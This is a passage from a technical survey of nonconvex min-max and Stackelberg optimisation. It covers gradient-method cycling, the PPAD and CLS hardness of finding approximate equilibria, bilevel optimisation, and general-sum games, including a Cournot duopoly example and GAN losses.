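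The origin is not an equilibrium either, because f_yy = c is positive there, which puts the follower at a local minimum. In fact, this game has no local min-max equilibrium. Its global solutions are (0, 1) and (0, -1), where the slope in x is not zero, and the leader stays at 0 only because the follower would switch between two distant peaks. The example shows that gradient methods can miss every stationary point, but not that they can miss a local min-max equilibrium.

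A second example from Hsieh and colleagues comes closer to showing that. With φ(z) = z²/4 - z⁴/2 + z⁶/6, they take f = x(y - 0.45) + φ(x) - φ(y), which has a stable stationary point near (0.08, 0.41) surrounded by two cycles. The inner cycle repels the players, so if they start outside it, they end up on the outer cycle and never reach the stable point. This point is an equilibrium only if y moves first, because f_yy is about 0.37 there, although Hsieh and colleagues call it desirable. Swapping the players' roles and changing the sign of f fixes this without changing any path. The point becomes a strict local min-max equilibrium, still surrounded by the repelling cycle.

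Several algorithms share these failures. Hsieh and colleagues prove that gradient descent-ascent, extragradient and several relatives all follow the same flow in the long run if their step sizes shrink to zero at a suitable rate. The result also covers versions in which the players take turns or the follower takes several steps for each step of the leader. If the players start near an attracting cycle and the steps are small enough, they converge to it with probability arbitrarily close to one. Extragradient's inward pull is proportional to the step size, so it fades as the steps shrink. In the first example, a fixed step well above c would keep the pull strong enough to reach the origin, although the origin is the wrong answer. In Hsieh and colleagues' experiments, adaptive methods such as Adam, which is common in GAN training, also failed on both games, and some tended to converge to max-min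 points.

### Which approximate solution the hardness results concern

Particular methods can fail by cycling, but a better method might avoid this. Complexity theory studies whether any method could work efficiently. In *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020) gave the first strong negative result, for a weaker kind of solution than the one Jin and colleagues defined.

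A point (a, b) is an (ε, δ)-local min-max equilibrium if the leader cannot lower f by ε or more by moving at most δ while the follower stays at b, and the follower cannot raise f by ε or more by moving at most δ while the leader stays at a. Neither player responds to the other's move, so this is an approximate local Nash equilibrium.

How hard it is to find such a point depends on δ. Let G bound the slope of f, and let L bound how fast the slope changes.

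- If δ is below ε/G, no allowed move can change f by ε, so every point qualifies.
- If δ is below √(2ε/L), a solution always exists. Curvature alone can change f by at most Lδ²/2, which is less than ε, so every stationary point qualifies.
- If δ is as large as the players' whole range, a solution may not exist, and deciding whether one does is NP-hard.

The hardness result concerns the middle range, where the definition is essentially a test of slopes. For example, f = sin(x + y) has no local Nash equilibrium, yet every point on a crest is an approximate one under this definition. With ε = 0.01, the leader would have to move about 0.14 to gain ε.

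A local min-max equilibrium in Jin and colleagues' sense satisfies the first-order conditions, so a fast method for finding one in every game would also find stationary points. But some games have no such equilibrium, and the hard examples may be among them. The hardness results rule out a fast method that always returns a stationary point, but they don't show how hard the search is in games known to contain a strict equilibrium.

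### What the complexity class and the query bound mean

Daskalakis and colleagues prove that finding such a point is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find. Its model problem uses a directed graph in which each node has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the graph consists of separate lines and loops. Given the start of one line, the task is to find another endpoint, which must exist because the line has to end somewhere. But the graph can have exponentially many nodes, described only by a short program that computes each node's neighbours, so following the line can take exponentially long.

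A PPAD-complete problem is in the class PPAD and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Computing a Nash equilibrium of a finite two-player game is another PPAD-complete problem. If any PPAD-complete problem had an algorithm whose running time grew only polynomially with the size of the input, all of them would. Most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists, but nobody has ruled one out.

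The query bound does not depend on this conjecture. Suppose an algorithm can access f only through its value and gradient at points the algorithm chooses. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that the number of points it must query is exponential in at least one of 1/ε, L, G and the number of variables. For minimisation, the number is proportional to L/ε.

They explain the contrast by what can be learned from function values. If f falls at every step along a path, its value at a point indicates how far along the path that point is. When one player lowers f and the other raises it, the same values can recur every few steps. A function can then contain a very long winding path along which its values never indicate how much of the path remains.

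### From coupled to separate constraints

The 2020 proof relies on coupled constraints, whereas in GANs and adversarial training each player usually has its own fixed set of options. This limitation mattered because, with coupled constraints, the query bound holds even when f is concave in y, a case that is tractable when the players' sets are separate.

Proofs that Nash equilibria are hard to compute often make one player imitate the other. This is a problem in a zero-sum game, because if one player wants x and y to be close, the other wants them to be far apart. Daskalakis and colleagues solved it by using coupled constraints to force x and y to stay close.

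Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, show that the problem remains PPAD-hard without coupled constraints. They build a function whose variables form blocks, one for each node of a logic circuit. A large distance between x and y in a block represents a 1, and a small distance represents a 0. Each block also encodes a second PPAD-hard problem. At any approximate stationary point, either the blocks agree with the circuit's logic, which solves the circuit problem, or x and y are close in some block where they should be far apart, which solves the second problem. Finding such a point is therefore PPAD-hard, even when the only constraint is that each variable lies between 0 and 1.

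This proof did not rule out an algorithm that makes few queries but does a great deal of computation between them. In May 2026, Bernasconi and colleagues ruled this out by proving the exponential query bound for separate constraints. The bound holds even if ε shrinks only polynomially as the number of variables d grows, and even if the algorithm can do unlimited computation between queries. It also holds if the algorithm can use second derivatives or derivatives of any fixed higher order. The bound does not cover a fixed tolerance ε, so an algorithm that needs about d^(1/ε) queries, for instance, remains possible.

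The problem remains hard for simple functions. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* that it is PPAD-hard for quadratic functions on a box, even if no variable is squared and each appears in at most three terms. Without the box, finding a stationary point of a quadratic function only requires solving a system of linear equations. With the box, each variable may be at its lower edge, at its upper edge or in between, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables. The difficulty lies in the computation rather than the queries, since the gradients at d + 1 points determine a quadratic function of d variables up to a constant.

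### One variable for each player

These constructions need many variables. In *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026) study the smallest case, in which each player picks one number between 0 and 1. An approximate fixed point of gradient descent-ascent is a point where a step, cut off at the edges of the square, moves the players by less than ε. The question is whether an algorithm can find one in time polynomial in the number of digits of accuracy. This is possible for minimisation in one variable, where the algorithm can use the sign of the slope to choose which half of the interval to keep.

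Their answer is almost certainly no. Any deterministic algorithm needs a number of queries at least proportional to 1/√ε. For ε = 10⁻¹², that is on the order of a million queries, whereas repeated halving takes about 40 steps. The proof uses a hidden staircase in the square that starts at the bottom left corner and only goes right or up. The only approximate fixed point is at the end of the staircase, and the algorithm has to follow the staircase to find it.

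Kalavasis and colleagues show that the problem is CLS-hard when the algorithm is given a program for f instead of a black box. CLS contains the problems in PPAD that can also be solved, perhaps very slowly, by repeatedly improving some quantity. Finding a stationary point in ordinary minimisation is as hard as any problem in CLS when many digits of accuracy are required.

This rules out a fast algorithm in two dimensions unless every problem in CLS is easy, but it does not determine the exact difficulty. CLS-hardness is weaker than the PPAD-hardness known for many variables, and the query bound does not cover randomized algorithms. There is also a gap between that lower bound and the number of queries needed to check a fine grid, which is on the order of 1/ε². Checking a grid is feasible at moderate accuracy, so the two-dimensional result mainly limits high-precision computation, while the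 results for many variables apply at much coarser accuracy.

### A method that cannot cycle

One way around these results is to give up speed and ask only for guaranteed convergence. STay-ON-the-Ridge, which Constantinos Daskalakis and three co-authors published in 2022, does this for smooth functions on a box. It starts at the corner where every variable is 0. A variable is settled if its slope is zero, or if it is at an edge and its player would only want to push it outside the box. The method settles the variables one at a time while keeping the earlier ones settled, which may mean moving along a curve where their slopes stay at zero. Following such a curve requires second derivatives.

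The game f = (x - 1/2)(y - 1/2) on the unit square shows how this works. Gradient descent-ascent circles the centre. STay-ON-the-Ridge proceeds as follows:

1. At (0, 0) the slope in x is -1/2, so the leader increases x until it reaches the edge at x = 1, where it is settled.
2. The slope in y is now 1/2, so the follower increases y. At y = 1/2 the slope in x reaches zero, and any further increase would make the leader want to turn back.
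3. The method therefore holds y at 1/2, which keeps the leader's slope at zero, and moves x back from the edge. At x = 1/2 the slope in y is zero too, and both variables are settled.

The method's path never loops back on itself, because each piece has at most one predecessor and one successor, and the first piece has no predecessor. The model problem of PPAD has a solution for the same reason.

The guarantee assumes that f is smooth and not degenerate, so that the curves are well defined and do not branch. The method then reaches a solution in finite time, but with no polynomial bound, as the hardness results suggest. The paper calls this solution a local min-max equilibrium, but it is only guaranteed to satisfy the first-order conditions, so inside the box the follower may still be at a local minimum.

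### Games with more structure

Fast global guarantees need assumptions about f, the best-known being that f is concave in y. If f is strongly concave in y, the best reply r(x) is unique and the leader has an ordinary minimisation problem with objective f(x, r(x)). When neither player's choice restricts the other's options, algorithms can find an approximate stationary point in a number of steps polynomial in 1/ε. Plain concavity is also enough for a polynomial guarantee if the follower's set is bounded, although the follower may then have several best replies and the leader's objective may have kinks.

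Weaker conditions allow f to curve upward in y, as long as the follower cannot get stuck. Let F(x) be the highest value of f(x, y) over all y. The Kurdyka-Łojasiewicz (KL) condition requires that

|f_y(x, y)| ≥ c (F(x) - f(x, y))^θ

for some positive constants c and θ. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition is the case θ = 1/2. Both mean that the follower's slope can be zero only at a globally best reply, so simple gradient ascent solves the follower's problem. Under PL, and under KL with suitable exponents, first-order methods again find approximate stationary points in polynomially many steps. These points are more meaningful than the stationary points of an arbitrary game, because the follower is then close to a best reply over its whole range. The leader, however, may still be at a saddle of F instead of a minimum.

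*Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex—Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods* (Dong, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reviews these conditions and their limits. Lu and Wang require the KL inequality only where the follower's reply is already nearly optimal. This allows bad local maxima elsewhere, but the follower has to start with a nearly optimal reply, and finding one still requires a global search.

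Other results rely on the Minty condition, which assumes there is a point z* that the two players' joint gradient step never points away from, wherever they are. Extragradient methods can then reach a stationary point from any start. But the condition implies that z* is a global Nash equilibrium, which many games do not have. Weak versions allow the step to point away from z* by a limited amount, but they still restrict the gradients everywhere in relation to one solution.

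Dong and colleagues offer an alternative that needs neither. They turn the game into a minimisation problem by adding to f a penalty that measures how much the follower could gain from a limited move. The penalty is zero exactly when f_y is zero. Gradient descent on the sum cannot cycle, because the sum falls at every step. They assume that the relevant region is bounded and that a small change in the slope f_y near the follower's stationary points implies a small change in y. For functions with continuous second derivatives, it is enough that f_yy is invertible at each of these points. The method then finds an ε-stationary point with a number of gradient evaluations proportional to 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

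This guarantee requires f_yy to be invertible but allows it any sign, so the method can stop where the follower has chosen badly. In an example from Dong and colleagues, (0, 0) is stationary with f = 0, although the follower could reach 12.5 by choosing differently. Near that point f(0, y) = y², so y = 0 is locally the follower's worst reply. The invertibility assumption also fails if one of the follower's peaks merges with a valley and disappears as the leader moves, because f_yy is zero where they meet. This happens in Hsieh and colleagues' first example at x = ±0.385c, so the new guarantee does not cover that game.

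### Followers with limited computing power

The remaining approach changes the solution concept instead of the class of games. Both the global definition and Jin and colleagues' local one assume that the follower finds its best available reply. In practice, the follower is an algorithm that may not find it. In 2020, Oren Mangoubi and Nisheeth Vishnoi proposed the greedy adversarial equilibrium for such followers.

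The follower starts from its current choice and may move only along paths on which f keeps rising at a minimum rate, though an additional rule lets it leave saddle points. The leader expects the follower to reach the highest value of f that such a path allows. A point is an equilibrium if y is approximately a local maximum of f and x is approximately a local minimum of the value after this greedy reply. The follower can move far along such a path, whereas in a local min-max equilibrium it can move only a short distance. However, it cannot pass through a region where f falls to reach a higher maximum.

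Mangoubi and Vishnoi prove that if f is bounded and its second derivatives do not change too abruptly, an approximate equilibrium of this kind always exists and their algorithm finds one from any starting point. The number of evaluations of f and its derivatives is polynomial in the number of variables, 1/ε and the bounds on f.

They later worked with Vijay Keswani and Sushant Sachdeva on a version that needs only first derivatives and shows why the search can be fast. The leader proposes a random change, the follower climbs from its current position until its slope is nearly zero, and the leader normally keeps the change only if f is lower after that climb. The value of f after the follower's reply therefore measures progress, as f itself does in minimisation. Since f is bounded, the leader cannot keep lowering this value forever, and the number of steps does not depend on the number of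 variables. The equilibrium does depend on how the leader draws its proposals, because a point can qualify even if some change would improve on it, provided the leader is unlikely to propose that change.

The hardness results do not apply to greedy equilibria, which need not be stationary points of the game. Whether a greedy equilibrium is a useful substitute depends on the follower. A GAN's discriminator learns by gradient ascent, so a greedy follower is a reasonable model of it. An attacker who studies a released classifier can restart the search many times, so a classifier that is safe against a greedy follower may not be safe against that attacker.

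## Why does the theory weaken in general-sum games?

Much of the zero-sum theory depends on the two players' costs summing to zero. This includes the result that gradient methods converge to an equilibrium if the follower updates fast enough. In many training problems the costs do not sum to zero, and these results can fail.

### One function or two

The definition of a local min-max equilibrium uses one function f for both players. In a general-sum game, the follower chooses its reply by f2 and the leader judges the result by f1, so one function is not enough. Applying min-max to f1 alone would describe a follower who wants only to harm the leader. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower minimises f2 regardless of the effect on the leader. Fiez and colleagues saw this as the main advantage of the Stackelberg definition, since it lets the definition extend to general-sum games, unlike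 min-max.

The standard example comes from economics. Salas (2025), in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*, traces it to Antoine Augustin Cournot, who in 1838 described two firms that sell the same good and choose their outputs independently. In 1934 Heinrich von Stackelberg changed the model so that one firm, the leader, knows how the other will respond. In the version that Fiez and colleagues use, the price is 100 minus the total output, or zero if the output exceeds 100. Each unit costs firm 1 an amount c1 = 5 to make and firm 2 an amount c2 = 2. If the firms produce q1 and q2, their profits are

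(100 - q1 - q2 - 5) q1 for firm 1, and (100 - q1 - q2 - 2) q2 for firm 2.

The costs f1 and f2 are these profits with the sign reversed. Firm 2 wants to maximize its own profit, so its best reply to q1 is (98 - q1)/2. If firm 1 leads and expects this reply, it produces 46 units. A min-max rule applied to f1 instead assumes that firm 2 wants only to harm firm 1. Firm 2 could then produce 100 units and drive the price to zero, so firm 1 would produce nothing.

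| Order of play | Firm 1's output | Firm 2's output | Price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous (Nash) | 30.67 | 33.67 | 35.67 | 940.4 | 1,133.4 |
| Firm 1 leads | 46 | 26 | 28 | 1,058 | 676 |
| Firm 2 leads | 22.25 | 50.5 | 27.25 | 495.1 | 1,275.1 |

These profits follow from the formulas. Fiez and colleagues also simulated the first two cases with noisy gradients, and their reported profits differ from these by less than 3%.

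### Why the Nash and Stackelberg equilibria separate

When firm 1 leads, it produces 46 units and firm 2 produces 26. If firm 2's output stayed fixed, firm 1's profit would rise at a rate of 23 per unit it cut. But firm 2 would respond to each unit cut by producing half a unit more, and each extra unit from firm 2 lowers firm 1's profit by about 46. The two effects cancel, so the total derivative of the leader's cost is zero, while its partial derivative with respect to the leader's output is not. In a zero-sum game, the two derivatives are equal at the follower's best response.

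The point (46, 26) is therefore not a stationary point of simultaneous gradient play, so the players cannot settle there at any timescale ratio. They converge instead to the Nash equilibrium at (30.67, 33.67). This is a strict Nash equilibrium but not a Stackelberg equilibrium, because a leader there that accounted for the follower's reply could raise its profit at a rate of about 15 per extra unit. In zero-sum games, every strict local Nash equilibrium is also a differential Stackelberg equilibrium, but this example shows that the rule can fail when the players' costs do not sum to zero.

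If the follower always has a unique best reply, the leader still does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, a known result that Fiez and colleagues restate. This is because the leader could commit to its choice in that equilibrium, and the follower's only best reply would then be its own equilibrium choice.

The follower has no such guarantee. Firm 2 earns 1,133 in simultaneous play but only 676 when firm 1 leads. In the cinema game, however, a friend who follows gets 4, more than the roughly 2.5 from the mixed-strategy equilibrium. With a single function f and pure strategies, neither player ever loses by moving second, but in the firms' game each firm earns the most by leading and the least by following.

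### Terms that leave every best response unchanged

Some general-sum games look almost zero-sum. Suppose a developer adds to f1 a term that depends only on y. For any fixed y the term is constant, so it does not change which x the leader prefers. The same is true for the follower when a term in x alone is added to f2. Two games that differ only by such terms are strategically equivalent. Each player has the same best response to every fixed choice by the other, so the games have the same Nash equilibria, and gradient play follows the same path in both.

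This equivalence fails when one player moves first. The leader's choice of x affects the follower's reply y, so adding a term in y alone to the leader's objective can change which x is best for the leader. Adding a term in x alone to the follower's objective still doesn't affect the follower's choice, because x is already fixed when the follower moves.

The following game shows how much this can matter:

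f1 = -0.75x² + xy

f2 = -f1 + y²/2 = 0.75x² - xy + y²/2.

The slope of f2 in y is y - x, so the follower's best reply is y = x. The leader's cost is then -0.75x² + x² = 0.25x², which is smallest at x = 0. The follower's cost also curves upward in y, so the origin is a differential Stackelberg equilibrium.

Subtracting y²/2 from f1 makes the game zero-sum, with f = -0.75x² + xy - y²/2. Each player's gradient in its own variable is unchanged, and the best reply is still y = x. But under that reply, f1 changes from 0.25x² to 0.25x² - 0.5x² = -0.25x², which the leader lowers by moving away from the origin. The origin is therefore an equilibrium of the general-sum game but not of the zero-sum game, even though gradient play behaves identically in both.

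The effect depends on the size of the extra term. If only a fraction p of y²/2 is subtracted from f1, the leader's value is (0.25 - p/2)x², so the origin remains an equilibrium as long as p is below one half. More generally, a differential Stackelberg equilibrium persists under any small enough smooth change to either cost, by the same argument as in zero-sum games. Such an equilibrium of a zero-sum game therefore moves only slightly if the costs are changed so that they only nearly cancel. However, the theorem by Fiez and colleagues that almost all local Stackelberg equilibria are differential applies only to zero-sum games.

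In some applications the difference is harmless. Fiez and colleagues test their method on a small GAN trained to learn a covariance matrix. Let E be the gap between the real and generated covariances, and W the discriminator's weight matrix. Both players' objectives include the sum of the products of matching entries of W and E, but only the discriminator's includes a penalty of (η/2)|W|². The discriminator's best response is W = E/η, which makes the generator's loss |E|²/η, compared with |E|²/(2η) in the strategically equivalent zero-sum game. Both losses are smallest when E is zero, so the optimal generator is the same in either game.

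### What happens to the gradient methods

A fast enough follower makes every strict equilibrium stable in zero-sum games, but not in the general-sum game with f1 = -0.75x² + xy. The Jacobian of the gradient-play flow has rows (1.5, -1) and (τ, -τ), and the product of its eigenvalues is -0.5τ. One eigenvalue is therefore positive at every ratio τ, so the origin is a saddle and the players move away from it for almost every starting point.

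A faster follower cannot help, because the problem is the leader's gradient. A very fast follower keeps y close to x, so the partial derivative that the leader follows, -1.5x + y, is about -0.5x. This is the slope of -0.25x², the leader's value in the zero-sum version of the game, so the leader is following the gradient for that game instead of the general-sum one.

The Stackelberg dynamics repair this by using the total derivative. Here r'(x) = 1 and the slope of f1 in y is x, so the total derivative is -0.5x + y. On the response curve y = x, it equals 0.5x, the slope of the leader's true value. Away from the curve, it still depends on y. In a zero-sum game, that dependence disappears at a stationary point, leaving a block of zeros in the Jacobian. Without those zeros, the eigenvalues can be complex. At τ = 1 they are about -0.25 ± 0.66i, so the players spiral into the origin. In general,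 the eigenvalues sum to 0.5 - τ, so the players move away from the equilibrium when the ratio τ is below 1/2. In zero-sum games, this method is stable at such points for every τ.

A worse failure is also possible, in which the method converges to a point where the follower has made the worst choice nearby. Take

f1 = x² - 1.5y² and f2 = xy - y²/2.

The slope of f2 in y is x - y, which is zero when y = x. But f2 curves downward in y, so this choice maximises the follower's cost. The formula for the total derivative applies whether that curvature is positive or negative. Here it gives r'(x) = 1 and Df1 = 2x - 3y, and the flow's matrix has rows (-2, 3) and (-τ, τ). Its eigenvalues have sum τ - 2 and product τ, so the origin is stable for every τ below 2. The origin also maximises the leader's cost along the line y = x, where that cost is -0.5x².

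If the leader stayed still, the follower would move away from the curve. The leader's movements bring it back, because each player's update depends on the other's position. In a zero-sum game, the block of zeros rules this out.

Fiez and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and their convergence theorem for general-sum games is weaker as a result. Let M be the matrix of derivatives of the two update directions, Df1/τ for the leader and D_y f2 for the follower. The theorem applies to a differential Stackelberg equilibrium at which M + Mᵀ is positive definite, an assumption that the zero-sum theorem does not need. With suitable step sizes, the distance to the equilibrium after k steps is then at most proportional to

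(1 - α/(2β))^(k/2),

where α is the square of the smallest eigenvalue of (M + Mᵀ)/2 and β is the largest eigenvalue of MᵀM.

The extra assumption is stricter than stability. It requires every diagonal entry of M to be positive. In the first example the leader's entry is -0.5/τ, so the theorem never covers that equilibrium, although the method converges to it whenever τ is above 1/2 and the steps are small. In the duopoly with firm 1 leading, the assumption holds for ratios up to about 9.9, while the equilibrium is stable at every ratio.

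Unlike gradient play, the Stackelberg dynamics do benefit from a large ratio τ. As τ grows, the eigenvalues again separate into two groups. The follower's curvature D_yy f2 governs one group, and the curvature of f1(x, r(x)) governs the other. If neither curvature matrix is singular, the point is stable for all large τ exactly when it is a differential Stackelberg equilibrium. For noisy gradients, Fiez and colleagues let τ grow without limit and prove that players who start close enough to such an equilibrium converge to it with probability one.

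Wang and colleagues state that their method, Follow-the-Ridge, extends to general-sum games with guarantees similar to those for zero-sum games. The leader has to use its total derivative, and the follower's correction keeps the same form. The change of coordinates from the zero-sum case then makes the Jacobian block triangular again. The eigenvalues become -0.5 and -τ in the first example and 1 and τ in the second, so the method passes both tests at every ratio.

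| Costs | Differential Stackelberg equilibrium at the origin? | Gradient play | Stackelberg dynamics | Follow-the-Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 = -0.75x² + xy, f2 = -f1 + y²/2 | Yes | Never stable | Stable for τ above 1/2 | Always stable |
| f1 = x² - 1.5y², f2 = xy - y²/2 | No | Never stable | Stable for τ below 2 | Never stable |

A method that anticipates only part of the opponent's reply can settle at a point that is neither a Nash nor a Stackelberg equilibrium. Fiez and colleagues compare their Stackelberg dynamics with LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), a method by Foerster and colleagues in which a player accounts for its opponent's next gradient step. The leader's update in LOLA has the same form as in the Stackelberg dynamics, except that the follower's learning rate replaces the inverse of the follower's Hessian. In the duopoly, the inverse Hessian is 1/2. With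 a learning rate of 0.1 in its place, firm 1 settles at an output of about 32.9, compared with 30.67 at the Nash equilibrium and 46 at the Stackelberg equilibrium.

### When the follower is indifferent

In all these examples, the follower has at most one candidate reply to each x. Ties between replies are harmless in a zero-sum game, but they add another difficulty when the two players have different cost functions, because the follower may be indifferent between replies that give the leader very different costs.

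Salas gives an example in which the leader chooses x to minimise |x| + y, and the follower chooses y between 0 and 1 to minimise -xy. If x is negative, the follower's best reply is y = 0 and the leader's objective is |x|. If x is positive, the best reply is y = 1 and the leader's objective is x + 1. At x = 0, every reply is equally good for the follower, so the leader's objective can be anything from 0 to 1.

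The optimistic version of the problem assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, so the cost at x = 0 is 0 and x = 0 is the solution. The pessimistic version assumes that the follower breaks ties against the leader, so the cost at x = 0 is 1. The leader does better at x = -0.01, where the cost is 0.01, and better still at x = -0.001, where it is 0.001. The cost can get arbitrarily close to 0 but never reach it, so the pessimistic problem has no solution.

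Fiez and colleagues, who use the pessimistic definition, remark that Stackelberg equilibria exist whenever the players choose from closed and bounded sets. Salas's example contradicts this for general-sum games, since it still has no equilibrium when x is restricted to between -1 and 1. Existence requires a further assumption. Unique best replies are enough if the costs are continuous. *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (2025) gives a weaker sufficient condition for smooth problems, that the set of best replies be lower semicontinuous. This means that whenever y is a best reply to x, every point near x has a best reply near y. The example fails this condition because y = 1 is a best reply to x = 0, but the only best reply to any negative x is 0.

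Research on bilevel optimisation, which studies the leader's problem in this form, has mostly used the optimistic version. According to *Bilevel Programming Problems* (2025), the pessimistic version is more common in game theory, but the optimistic one is easier to handle. If the follower's problem is convex and regular enough, it can be replaced by its optimality conditions, which leaves a single optimisation problem. The pessimistic version adds a third level, because for each x one must also find which of the follower's best replies is worst for the leader. *A true single-level reformulation for pessimistic bilevel optimization* (2026) notes that the pessimistic version has received less attention for general problems, although it is the natural choice for a leader who cannot count on cooperation.

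Even the optimistic version has two forms, which have the same global solutions but can have different local ones. In the first, the leader chooses only x and expects the follower's best reply that most favours the leader. In the second, the leader chooses both x and y, with y restricted to best replies. Suppose the follower is always indifferent between y = 1 and y = -1, and the leader's cost is x² if y = 1 and x - 1 if y = -1. In the second form, (0, 1) is a local solution because y = -1 is not close to y = 1. In the first form, x = 0 is not a local solution, because the leader expects y = -1 and gains by lowering x. *Bilevel Programming Problems* considers the first form more reasonable for a leader who cares only about its value, not which reply produces it. But the second form better describes a follower that learns by small steps, because such a follower cannot jump from one reply to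 the other.

Ties that come from redundant weights are usually harmless. If both players' costs depend on the follower's weights only through the network's output, weight settings that produce the same output give the leader the same cost too.

### How irregular the leader's problem can be

Ties and jumps in the follower's reply affect the shape of the leader's problem. In a smooth zero-sum game, the leader minimises F(x), the maximum of f(x, y) over y. Suppose the follower's set is closed and bounded, and the slope of f in x changes at a rate of at most L as x moves. Then f(x, y) + (L/2)|x|² is convex in x for every y. Since the maximum of convex functions is convex, F(x) + (L/2)|x|² is also convex, which means F is weakly convex. F can have kinks, as in the game f = xy with y between -1 and 1, where F(x) = |x|, but it cannot jump, and L limits how sharply it can curve downward.

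Nothing of the kind holds for two costs. Bolte, Lê and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming*, prove that essentially any function can be the leader's objective, even if f1 and f2 are smooth to every order. The function only has to be lower semicontinuous, meaning that if it jumps at a point, its value there is the lower one. For a function g that is finite everywhere, the proof takes three steps:

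1. The points (x, y) with y at least g(x) form a closed set.
2. By a theorem of Whitney, some smooth function h is zero exactly on that set.
3. Let f2 = h² and f1 = y. Every y at or above g(x) is then a best reply, and the optimistic leader expects the lowest of them, which is g(x).

The leader's objective could therefore be the Weierstrass function, which is continuous but differentiable nowhere. It could also be the Cantor staircase, which climbs from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere. A gradient method started at a random point on the staircase would not move, because the slope there would be zero.

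This construction relies on enormous numbers of ties, but a better treatment of ties would not solve the problem. Bolte and colleagues show this with a second construction, in which f1 and f2 are polynomials, the follower is unconstrained, and all tied replies give the leader the same cost. It can produce any function whose graph can be described by polynomial equations and inequalities, including functions with jumps. Jumps can also occur when the follower's problem is convex. In Salas's example, the follower's cost is linear in y, and the leader's value jumps at x = 0.

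Strong convexity prevents these irregularities. If f2 is smooth and strongly convex in y, and y is unconstrained, the follower has a unique reply that varies smoothly with x, and the leader's objective is smooth too. Bolte and colleagues note that much of the work on bilevel methods in machine learning assumes strong convexity, although many of the applications do not satisfy it. A differential Stackelberg equilibrium satisfies it locally, because D_yy f2 is positive definite there. The local theory therefore still holds near such points, but the irregular examples show that little can be assumed elsewhere.

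Bolte and colleagues also prove that deciding whether the leader can get its cost below a given number is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, even if both costs are polynomials of degree at most five and the follower chooses from a box. The class Σ₂ᵖ contains questions of the form "is there a choice such that, for every reply, some easily checked condition holds?" The proof starts from the problem of deciding, given a list of whole numbers and a range, whether the range contains a total that no selection from the list adds up to. The leader proposes a total, and the follower searches for a selection that matches it. In an NP problem, every correct "yes" answer has a short proof. Here, even someone who knows the right total would have to rule out every selection, and most computer scientists believe that this makes such problems strictly harder than those in NP.

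This result does not by itself show that problems with two costs are harder than problems with one, because global min-max problems also have the form of one choice followed by all replies. Linear games give a clearer comparison. Jeroslow first showed that the leader's problem can be NP-hard even if both costs and all constraints are linear. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) extends this to a leader who controls a single number, and its proof also covers the pessimistic version. The zero-sum version of that problem is easy. If the follower maximises the same linear function that the leader minimises, the value after the reply is concave in x, even if x limits the follower's options. A concave function of one variable is lowest at an end of its range, so if the follower has a feasible reply throughout the range, the leader only has to solve two linear programs,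 one at each end, and compare the results.

### A global guarantee for Nash equilibria

With enough structure, gradient methods can still have global guarantees in general-sum games, although the best recent result concerns Nash equilibria. Chao and Etesami (2026), in *Global Convergence to Nash Equilibrium in Nonconvex General-Sum Games*, study games with any number n of players under what they call the n-sided PL condition. It requires each player's cost to satisfy the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition in that player's own variable:

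|D_i f_i|² ≥ 2μ (f_i - lowest value of f_i over player i's choices),

where D_i f_i is the slope of player i's cost in its own variable, the other players' choices stay fixed and μ is a positive constant. A player whose own slope is zero is then at a global best response, so the points where all these slopes are zero are exactly the Nash equilibria. Chao and Etesami assume that at least one exists.

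There can be several, and some may be bad for everyone. In one of their examples, two players share the cost

(x₁ - 1)²(x₂ + 1)² + (x₁ + 1)²(x₂ - 1)².

The cost is 0 at (1, 1) and (-1, -1). The point (0, 0) has a cost of 2, but it is also a Nash equilibrium because neither player can improve on it alone.

The condition does not guarantee fast convergence either. In the simplest method, one randomly chosen player takes a gradient step at each iteration. Chao and Etesami measure progress by adding up what each player could gain by switching to its best response, a total that is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. A step reduces the moving player's possible gain but can increase the others'. If these increases never cancel more than a fixed fraction κ < 1 of the reduction, the expected total shrinks by a constant factor at each step. Otherwise the method may converge much more slowly or not at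 all. For zero-sum games, earlier work had shown that the corresponding two-sided condition is enough for constant-factor convergence when the players take turns.

Chao and Etesami therefore designed an adaptive method. It estimates every player's best response with a short run of gradient descent and uses the estimates to correct the step where the side effects are too strong. The expected total shrinks by a constant factor in two of the three cases the method distinguishes and does not increase in the third. In one of their two-player tests, the adaptive method reached the Nash equilibrium from various starting points, while the simple method did not.

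They also tested the adaptive method on Cournot competition, where it converged faster than the two methods they compared it with. The duopoly with costs of 5 and 2 satisfies their condition too, since each firm's cost is strongly convex in its own output. But their theory concerns the equilibrium at (30.67, 33.67), where the firms act simultaneously. A firm that can commit first would still want to produce 46 units, and the n-sided condition does not guarantee that the method will find that point.

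## Which GAN objectives are general-sum, and what does regularisation change?

GAN developers usually start from the zero-sum objective V and change one network's loss if training stalls or diverges. The resulting game can be general-sum, but whether it still behaves like a zero-sum game depends on which terms contribute to each network's gradient.

One way to check whether a GAN is equivalent to a zero-sum game is to add the two players' costs. If they sum to a function of the generator's weights x plus a function of the discriminator's weights y, the game is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game with the same Nash equilibria. If the sum contains a term that mixes x and y, this equivalence is not guaranteed, although particular equilibria may still coincide.

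### The original loss and the non-saturating loss

The original GAN is a zero-sum game with objective V. In practice, the generator's cost usually omits the term E[log D(s)], because changing the generator does not affect the scores of real samples. The two players' costs then sum to -E[log D(s)], which depends only on the discriminator, so the game is still strategically equivalent to the original.

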